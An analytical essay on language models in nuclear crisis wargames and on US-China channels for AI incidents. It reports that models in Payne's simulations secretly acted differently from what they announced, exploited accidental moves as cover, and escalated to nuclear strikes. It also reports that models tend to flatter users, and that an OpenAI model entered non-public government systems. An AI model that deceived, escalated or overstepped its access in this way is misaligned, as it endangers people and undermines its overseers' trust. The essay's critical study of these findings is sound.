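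Newer models rarely choose to use nuclear weapons when they have milder options. In the escalation scenarios that Jensen and colleagues wrote, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent. But *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 83 to 100 percent. Jensen and colleagues also tested both models, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers set up the choice.

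The language of the question can also affect a model's answer. In two of the three scenarios in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, models from the Claude family launched 52 times in 180 English runs but only 5 times in 180 Japanese runs. An American and a Japanese analyst could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and get different advice.

Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who saw only one confident answer could not tell that another run might have produced a different one.

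### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had AI models both fight and judge an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios were a test of a country's alliances, a race for rare minerals, two contests between a rising and a declining power, fear of a first strike, a threat to the regime's survival, and a stand-off over a strategic territory. Four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

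On each turn, both players assessed the opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 described actions. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on cities, but hid the scores from the players. All-out conventional war scored 100, and the first use of a nuclear weapon scored 450.

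| How the models misjudged opponents, in points on Payne's scale | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of a forecasting error | 97 | 85 | 149 |
| Average lean (plus means the opponent acted more harshly than forecast) | +43 | −6 | −55 |
| Average miss when the forecast was too mild | 135 | 172 | 179 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too mild | 11% | 6% | 8% |

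GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression from opponents, and Gemini too much. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but when it underestimated an opponent, it missed by more than GPT-5.2 did.

These averages are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Recalling an ambassador scores 10 and striking deep inside enemy territory scores 90, so an 80-point error could mean confusing a diplomatic protest with a major war. Near the top, a 100-point error is a single step. Payne also counted a forecast as exact if it fell within 50 points of the move, so a forecast of a military exercise would count as exact even if the rival launched those deep strikes.

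Forecasts were worst when an opponent stopped behaving as it had before. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. Near the end of one of these games, Gemini pointed to GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out and forecast an all-out conventional assault. GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. Gemini had relied on a record that no longer applied, as the CIA's analysts did about Cuba in 1962.

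Some of the assessments Payne admires came from the models' instructions rather than from the play. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described its opponent as erratic, with a "dangerously high risk tolerance", which Payne presents as a perceptive reading of Gemini. But Payne's briefing for anyone facing that country already described its leader as erratic and rated the leader's risk tolerance "dangerously high". Payne answers the general worry about such cues by noting that each model played both countries and kept its own style. That defends the findings about style, but an official who took this assessment for independent analysis would be mistaken, because it repeats the briefing.

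### GPT-5.2's reading of Claude

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low. In the middle range of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its moves. In its private notes, it described this as a choice made to avoid looking weak.

GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of exceeding its stated intentions as incompetence. It wrote that the habit showed "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either misjudged how others would read its moves or could not control its own escalation. In another game it suggested that Claude might be overestimating how much nuclear signalling could achieve. Payne calls this projection, and it is a form of mirror imaging. GPT-5.2 favoured consistency and restraint, and it explained a rival that behaved otherwise as one trying to be restrained and failing.

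Payne says the models did this only occasionally, and gives quotations instead of a count. The notes are also imperfect evidence of why a model acted, since a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. The forecasting figures support the wider claim better, because GPT-5.2's tendency to expect mild behaviour appeared across about 280 forecasts.

Using one model to play both sides of a crisis could mislead planners. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game lasted 19 turns and reached a nuclear attack on a military base in an opponent's homeland. A staff that used GPT-5.2 to play both sides would have forecast a long, quiet stand-off. Payne ran each pairing only once in this scenario, so chance may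 explain part of the difference.

### Moves that nobody chose

GPT-5.2's suggestion that Claude could not control its own escalation was sometimes true, because Payne had built accidents into the game. Whenever a player chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps harsher. The player learned that the move was an accident, but the opponent saw only the move, as a government would if it were hit by a rival's malfunction.

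Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move was unintended, although Payne's instructions had prompted the models to consider doing so. Some wrote that they would exploit the confusion, and Claude noted that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Opponents took accidents as evidence of character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their intentions and overlook their circumstances, which Jervis also found in governments.

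Payne's evidence for that comparison is mixed. Assuming that every nuclear-level move was deliberate was often reasonable, since a player who did so would have been right at least 85 percent of the time. In one of Payne's examples, Gemini complains that Claude exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of exactly four accidents in five turns is 5 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85, or about 0.2 percent, so Claude almost certainly chose some of those moves. The failure is instead that the assessments Payne quotes assign no probability to an accident.

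*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published online, objects that the rule could only make moves harsher. Three games ended in full nuclear war, two of them because of the rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded campaign of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the program changed both moves to attacks on cities. Both games then ended before anyone could respond to the news that the attack was an accident. Payne acknowledges this in the text, but the totals still count both games as GPT-5.2 reaching full nuclear war, and some footnotes describe the attacks as its choice.

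The objection also applies lower on the scale. If a model chose to move nuclear weapons forward, a three-step accident could result in firing one, so the headline finding that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games may include some games where this happened only by accident. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its moves. Accidents cannot explain all of the escalation, however. Claude threatened to destroy the opponent's cities in about two-thirds of its games, and Payne quotes its written reasons for doing so.

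Payne's scoring rule may have mattered as much as the accidents. Whichever side acted more harshly on a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which Payne finds alarming and tentatively attributes to training or to concern about reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game punished concessions. If a government built a simulator on the belief that firmness wins, its simulated rivals would never back down, and the government might cite this as evidence for the belief.

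### When both sides use such models

Payne's players all followed the same rules, but in a real crisis two governments would use different systems, each built on its own assumptions and updated with news of the other side's reactions. Johnson argues that AI-generated scenarios could then cause the events they forecast. Leaders who repeatedly saw an unlikely catastrophe forecast would come to see it as normal, they would be given a confident label in place of an ambiguous signal, and each side would take the other's precautions as confirmation of its fears.

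Johnson illustrates this with an invented crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. American commanders raise their alert level and disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system classifies these moves as preparation for an attack, with a likelihood of 91 percent, so China readies its missile brigades. The American system detects the missile movements and raises its estimate to 95 percent.

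The mistake is in the last step. Going from 82 to 95 percent raises the odds from about 4.6 to 1 to 19 to 1, roughly a fourfold increase. That is correct only if China would be four times as likely to ready its missiles when it planned an attack as when it did not. This might have been true before the Americans went on alert. Afterwards, China would also ready its missiles out of fear, even if it had no plan to attack. If it were just as likely to ready them in either case, the missile movement would not be evidence of a planned attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 82 percent.

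A designer could correct for this by telling the system what its own side had done. But the system would also need to estimate how a frightened rival behaves, which American analysts failed to do in 1984. The other side's system would need the same correction. Human staffs can fall into such a loop without AI, as the KGB did when it demanded alarming reports and was then alarmed by them, but software could complete the loop in minutes.

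Johnson's story is an illustration and cannot show how often this would happen. Johnson wrote it with the help of language models, including ChatGPT, partly to show how they depict a crisis. If models learn mostly about escalation, they would probably write a story that ends this way.

Using the same model on both sides would not necessarily prevent escalation either. One of Payne's games between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns, after one copy threatened to destroy the other's cities. Each copy rated the other's threats as credible and responded by escalating.

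### Would officers trust the assessment?

A bad forecast does harm only if somebody acts on it. In a 2025 experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly by the shape of its wings and tail. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer.

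Cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the algorithm was right. In the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. These percentages probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. They are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets should have had an algorithm's advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

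The cadets cared little whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that it had been extensively tested. Trusting a tested algorithm makes sense for identifying aircraft, because testers can check it against thousands of known examples, but there is no comparable set of known crises for checking a model of a rival leader's intentions. A developer could run such a model through invented crises and truthfully call it extensively tested, and a careful officer might then wrongly trust it on that basis.

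The cadets could also check the wing themselves, whereas an officer who reads that a rival is probably bluffing has nothing comparable to check. The cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The study is good evidence that training and experience with AI may protect officers against simple errors, but it provides little evidence about whether a general would overrule a forecast of war. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, suggests that this would depend on the leader, since flexible thinkers and leaders attached to a doctrine would treat the same advice differently.

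### A model as a critic

Johnson cites Holmes and Wheeler, who argue that a machine's "detached and unemotional analysis" can help leaders understand an opponent and give them more room for restraint. A model does not get tired or have a career to protect, so it can give a minister an unwelcome explanation of a rival's behavior that an official might withhold.

In the first-strike scenario of Payne's games, the instructions included a warning that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange" it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won. In the same scenario against a different opponent, Gemini accepted the warning and chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn. A leader would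 have received either a useful challenge to the warning or a dangerous endorsement of it, depending on which company's model the staff had bought.

The models were better at identifying a possible danger than at judging how likely it was. Before one of its defeats, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it then forecast only another threat. A staff would do better to ask such a model for explanations the staff has missed than for the probability of an attack.

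It could also test whether an assessment depends on its framing. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the options and changing the country. An analyst could go further and swap the two countries' names, or rewrite the briefing as the rival's staff would write it. If the rival looks aggressive only in the home side's version, the apparent hostility came from how that briefing was written.

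Jervis wanted the person who argues for an unpopular theory to believe in it, and a model has no such commitment. Johnson warns that language models also tend to agree with their users, so a president who reveals a preference before asking for objections may get weak ones. A blind spot that the model shares with its users is harder to remove. In 1962 the CIA's analysts assumed that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Cuba. A model that had learned about Moscow mainly from American writing might have assumed the same.

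## Hotlines, notifications and incident channels

A government can correct a rival's mistaken assumption only if its messages reach people who can act on them. The United States and the Soviet Union built several ways of doing this during the Cold War, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to build one for AI. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps that make a state's conduct easier for others to interpret. The evidence on how they work is historical and mostly concerns ships, troops and missiles. Evidence on military AI is limited to official texts, proposals and inference, and there is no public case of a government using such a channel in a crisis.

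### What the Cold War measures did

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow addressed delays in communication. During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter that Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a harsher letter, and some of Kennedy's advisers wondered whether hardliners had overruled Khrushchev. They had to guess who was making the decisions in Moscow, partly because they had no quick way to ask. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to link their capitals by teleprinter, with each side writing in its own language.

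The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off Egypt. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to the scene and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Soviet officers who saw American jets flying towards the fighting might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining it. Two days later Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

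American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided, as the American destroyer *Walker* did with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. A government that heard about a collision could not easily tell whether the captain had been reckless or had been ordered to ram. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required ships to keep clear of each other and signal their manoeuvres, and barred them from simulating attacks by, for example, aiming missile launchers at a passing vessel. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review how the rules were working.

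American naval officers credited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with a large fall in serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies. But the navies counted the incidents themselves, and relations between the two countries were already improving in 1972, so the agreement may deserve only part of the credit. It also could not stop a captain from following orders to break it. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed. After sixteen years under the agreement, though, the Americans had little reason to mistake the bumping for bad seamanship.

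Governments announced exercises in advance because manoeuvres can hide preparations for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states promised 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 lengthened the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and allowed inspections. Vague notices did little good. When Moscow announced a huge exercise near Poland in 1981 without giving the exercise's name or the number of troops, Washington complained that Moscow had broken its Helsinki promise.

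Notification rules based on troop numbers also miss exercises like Able Archer, in which headquarters staff mostly practised sending messages. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year.

A missile test can look like an attack for its first few minutes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. In 1988 they extended this to at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the launch and impact areas. Notice helps only if it reaches radar operators. In January 1995 Russian operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and raised an alarm that reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the operators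 had not received the message. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the alarm was.

Washington and Moscow had already created offices to handle such messages between themselves. Under an agreement of September 1987, each government ran a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where staff sent and received notices in fixed formats around the clock. The centres have stayed in use even though relations have become much worse. In November 2024 Russia fired a new type of missile, capable of carrying nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent an automatic notice through the centre 30 minutes beforehand, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving a warning shortly before the launch.

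Nobody can prove that these measures prevented a war, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. They also dealt with things an observer could see or count, such as the distance between two ships or the date of a launch, but a headquarters' reliance on its software cannot be observed this way.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Diplomats and an official from the White House National Security Council led it. The talks produced no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of these early contacts modest. Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of an official dialogue at their Beijing summit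 in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The next talks were between Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who met in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

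The White House published the results of the state visit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), within about a day of the American one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the AI passages from both.

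| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
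| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two passages are otherwise nearly identical. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference in terms may only reflect his taste. But according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new name, and Beijing ignored it the next day. The difference could matter if an official later had to decide whether a fault counted as an "SI incident". Most people would call the most advanced chatbots super intelligence, but might not use the term for a program that labels ships in satellite images.

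Neither text is a treaty. Lonergan notes that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanism and do not restrain either country's AI development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected officials to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese text does not mention testing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

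On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange promised in both September texts. Trump and Xi were due to meet that week at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and during November they agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. It remains unclear whether officials also held the exchange or, if they did, what it produced.

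### What remains undefined

The public texts don't define what should trigger an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, or what each side would tell the other. A low threshold would fill the channel with reports of software bugs, and a duty officer who reads dozens of trivial alerts may skim the important one. If the threshold were high, the channel would sit idle, and the first real message might go to people who had never practised answering one. The Cold War centres avoided this lack of practice through a regular flow of routine notices.

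Bessent expects either government to notify the other swiftly, but neither has published a deadline. Officials may also be slow to learn about an incident. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. The trade magazine *Information Age* reported in November that the Australian government heard about it only in September. If the model had entered a Chinese service instead, Washington could not have used a channel between governments to warn Beijing until OpenAI told it what had happened.

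Nobody has said who would staff the channel. The choice matters because a message about a missile battery is useless to someone who cannot reach the battery's commander. Trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks on both sides, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University analysts. The analysts expect the talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The negotiators meet often and know each other, which helps when other contacts break down. But they do not command forces, and a Treasury official who received an alert at night would have to find someone at the Pentagon who understood it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will end up with "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can set thresholds and authorise a response.

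Military decision support is probably outside the channel for now. The Chinese text covers the armed forces separately. It reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and that passage does not mention AI. However, neither text excludes military systems, and the American proposal concerned threats to national security, which could include a faulty target list. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) called the Chinese statement light on details.

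Both arrangements could therefore miss an error in decision support. Civilian officials who handle AI incidents might regard a mistaken strike as a military matter, while the officers on the military line might have no procedure for reporting that software had misled them.

### Proposals for military AI

The proposal closest to the Cold War model is an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests basing it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement and using it as a forum where governments share information about military systems that use machine learning. The agreement could also build on the maritime safety talks that American and Chinese officers already hold.

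Such an agreement would suit uncrewed ships and aircraft. A captain can see from the bridge whether a drone boat is keeping its distance, just as captains in the 1970s could see whether a destroyer was. An observer has nothing similar to check when a rival uses decision support, so the agreement would help more with delegation than with reliance, unless the governments also agreed to discuss afterwards how a decision went wrong.

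In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. In their view, past dialogues lasted when they met regularly, kept to a narrow subject and had practical value for both sides. They would handle military AI in the physical world through existing defence channels, including a telephone line between the two defence ministries, so officers would review a mistaken strike.

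A review that fully explained an error could, like a weapon's logs, reveal how the software finds its targets. A navy could instead disclose only the kind of error and what it had changed in response. Its rival would have to trust this account at first, but could watch whether the error happened again.

Governments could also announce exercises in which staffs use AI. This would help most when a headquarters tries software that issues orders much faster than before, since a rival monitoring its radio traffic might mistake the burst of messages for preparations to attack. A notice could give the dates, name the headquarters and say that staff were testing new planning software, without describing the software. It would be difficult to set a threshold for notification. The Stockholm negotiators could count tanks, but the same program might run on ten screens or ten thousand, and most staffs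 may soon use some AI in every exercise. A rule covering only new procedures for nuclear or long-range missile forces would produce fewer but more useful notices.

Shared vocabularies would help most in the alerts themselves. In the earlier example, an officer approves a strike on a survey ship because software has labelled it a missile boat. Someone would send an alert about this only if the term "AI incident" covers wrong advice that a person followed, as well as action that a system takes without approval. The glossaries that American and Chinese experts have written could be the starting point for a short list of categories, such as unapproved action, mistaken identification and tampering by an outsider. A duty officer could then choose a category without having to write an explanation in a foreign language.

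The two governments do not always want such clarity. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, both promised a relationship of "strategic stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded from their accounts that they meant different things by it. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Vague wording can help two leaders announce a success at a summit, but in a missile alert it could make the reader prepare for the wrong event.

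Joint crisis exercises would address a weakness of the existing wargames, in which Americans usually play the Chinese side. Some Chinese scholars have suggested joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. In a joint exercise, an American player could send a message such as "our system misidentified your ship" and learn from a Chinese officer, serving or retired, whether anyone would believe it. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports discussions of crisis decision-making among think tanks, scholars and retired officers, and thinks the consensus they reach could eventually help official talks. However, unofficial players cannot commit their governments, and in a real crisis the decision makers may not know what the players learned.

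Experts disagree about how much to attempt now. An analysis published by Brookings describes a proposed crisis mechanism, with red lines on matters including autonomous military escalation, as more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. An article in China-US Focus from around the time of the 2024 talks predicted that the most useful work on AI and military security would happen outside government. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, would begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. These exchanges would build working relationships, but in the meantime they would do little to help if a strike were misread.

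### The Chinese ship and the new channel

In spring 2026, American commanders planned to intercept a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. This near miss happened months before the two governments agreed to create the channel, but the table is written as if the channel already existed. The last row is hypothetical because the Americans called off the operation.

| Moment | What American officials believed | Would they have sent an AI alert? | What a message could have done |
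|---|---|---|---|
| The false report circulates | The ship carries parts for a nuclear weapons programme | No, because they know of no AI error | Asked Beijing about the cargo |
| Officials discover the chatbot's role and cancel | The report is wrong | Perhaps, but nothing has happened to the ship | Explained any aircraft that Beijing had seen |
| A boarding team finds nothing | The report may be wrong | Only if someone checks how the analyst wrote it | Admitted the mistake and promised to leave |

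For most of the episode, nobody with access to an AI channel knew that an AI had made a mistake, so nobody would have thought to use it. An alert system for AI incidents depends on someone first recognising that an AI incident has happened, and here that recognition came at almost the same time as the decision to stop.

A question about the cargo would have gone through ordinary diplomatic channels and probably would not have settled much, because Beijing would have denied carrying nuclear components whether or not they were aboard. If they were, the question would also have warned the crew, so commanders would have been reluctant to ask. An offer from Beijing to let inspectors see the cargo at the next port would have been more informative, since a government with something to hide would be less likely to make it.

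After the cancellation, Washington could have sent a message like Johnson's about the *Liberty*, telling Beijing that any aircraft near the ship had turned back and that no operation would follow. But if Beijing had noticed nothing, the message would have revealed a plan to board a Chinese ship, so a government in that position will usually stay silent.

A message from Beijing might have done the most good. If Chinese officials had noticed aircraft heading for the ship and asked Washington why, through a channel with a fast, competent staff, someone outside the operation would have had to look for the reason, find the intelligence report and perhaps ask where it came from. A sceptical reader might then have found the chatbot earlier than the officials did. This would require a channel through which the possible victim can ask questions, whereas Bessent has described one through which each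 government reports incidents involving its own models.

If the team had boarded the ship, speed would have mattered more than a full explanation. A message within the first hour, saying that the search had found nothing and the team was leaving, would have reached Beijing before officials there decided the motive was coercion or a pretext. The explanation about the chatbot could have followed a few days later. The planned military memorandum would probably be the better route for the first message, because the officers receiving it would decide whether to send ships.

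### Objections and replies

The most common objection to hotlines is that calls go unanswered. After the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week, although the two countries had set up a leaders' hotline the year before. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, Chinese officials did not respond to the American ambassador in Beijing for hours. In February 2023 Beijing declined a call between defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China-US Focus cites problems of this kind as a reason to doubt the value of a hotline for AI incidents.

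These failures were mostly political. Chinese leaders wanted to show anger or had not yet decided what to say, and a better phone line would not have helped. Beijing has also suspended military contacts in protest, including the maritime safety talks after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. The talks resumed in 2024, and in September of that year China gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. Routine notices may hold up better than leaders' calls because a duty officer can send them without a political decision and nobody loses face by reading them. An automatic alert about a faulty system would have the same advantages, unless Beijing saw the alert itself as a humiliating admission.

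Governments can also send false messages over a hotline. When Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter publicly called this false, since Soviet forces had killed the Afghan president who had supposedly invited them. The two governments still kept the line, and in 1984 they agreed to add fax machines to it.

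The effect of possible lies on an AI channel depends on timing, as an invented example shows. Suppose again that software faults cause 30 percent of unexplained attacks. After a fault, 80 percent of governments send an honest alert within an hour, and after a deliberate attack, 25 percent send a false one. An alert would raise the chance of a fault to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.175), or about 58 percent. No alert in that hour would lower it to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.525), or about 10 percent. Alerts would be somewhat believable, but silence, like a refusal to open the logs, would suggest that the attack was deliberate.

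Now suppose that investigators usually need a day to find a fault, so only 20 percent of honest governments can report one within the hour. An alert in the first hour would lower the chance that the incident was a fault to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.175), or about 26 percent, because a deliberate attacker has an excuse ready while most honest governments are still looking for the cause. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing that the first message should include only what the sender already knows, such as that leaders ordered no attack and have halted similar systems, and that the cause can follow later. The victim could at least partly check the halt.

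The hardest disagreement is over whether safety measures permit risky conduct. Chinese officials have long argued that rules for safe encounters make it easier for American forces to operate close to China. The defence minister Li Shangfu told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that foreign warships and aircraft could best avoid incidents by staying away. Americans usually reply that the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked because it did not address where ships could go, but Beijing objects to that omission.

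The Chinese argument is logically sound, but it depends on numbers nobody has measured. If a measure cuts the risk of each encounter by 40 percent, total risk falls unless encounters rise by more than two-thirds, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.67. An increase that large seems unlikely for warships, since fuel, crews and politics limit how often they sail, but software is easier to multiply. A military that expected its rival to accept an explanation for errors might put poorly tested decision support into many headquarters at once. A rule that each alert must also report what the sender has switched off would discourage careless use.

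Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, said after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. American officials fear that a safety measure will eventually restrict their AI, while Chinese officials fear that it will remove a constraint on American forces. A narrow channel for reporting accidents is easier to defend against both objections than an agreement with red lines.

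A channel also does not address the main reason a state might take such risks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear powers are more likely to use AI dangerously when they doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. A government with that fear might automate its warning or response systems to save minutes, and a rival's promise to call after an accident would do little to reassure it.

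## Showing a rival that people make the decisions

A government can also try to reassure a rival before anything goes wrong, by promising that people will make its most dangerous decisions. Several governments have made such promises since 2022. The texts and votes are public, but outsiders cannot tell whether any rival changed its estimate because of them. The rest of the case for such reassurance consists of theory, invented examples and one simulation.

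### What governments have promised

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before. On other military AI, the two leaders stressed only the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

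The nuclear pledge in the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025), from a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes that decision from the rest of nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects attacks, informs leaders and transmits their orders. Under the statement, AI could write the warning that a leader reads, rank the possible responses and pass on the order, provided that the leader made the choice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, sees the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgement in carrying out a launch either. That consensus may exist, but the statement does not mention carrying out a launch.

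The two leaders also gave up little by making the pledge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand important decisions to anyone else, and that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission, a post Xi holds, can order a nuclear launch. If so, Washington could have expected Xi to keep control even without the pledge. It had much less reason to be sure how the information reaching Xi was put together.

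Earlier Western pledges went further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). The word "informing" extends the promise to the officer who reports a missile launch and the analyst who interprets it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint document on the subject during a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year. But each government decides which actions are critical, and an officer who accepts every assessment the software produces still counts as a human in the loop.

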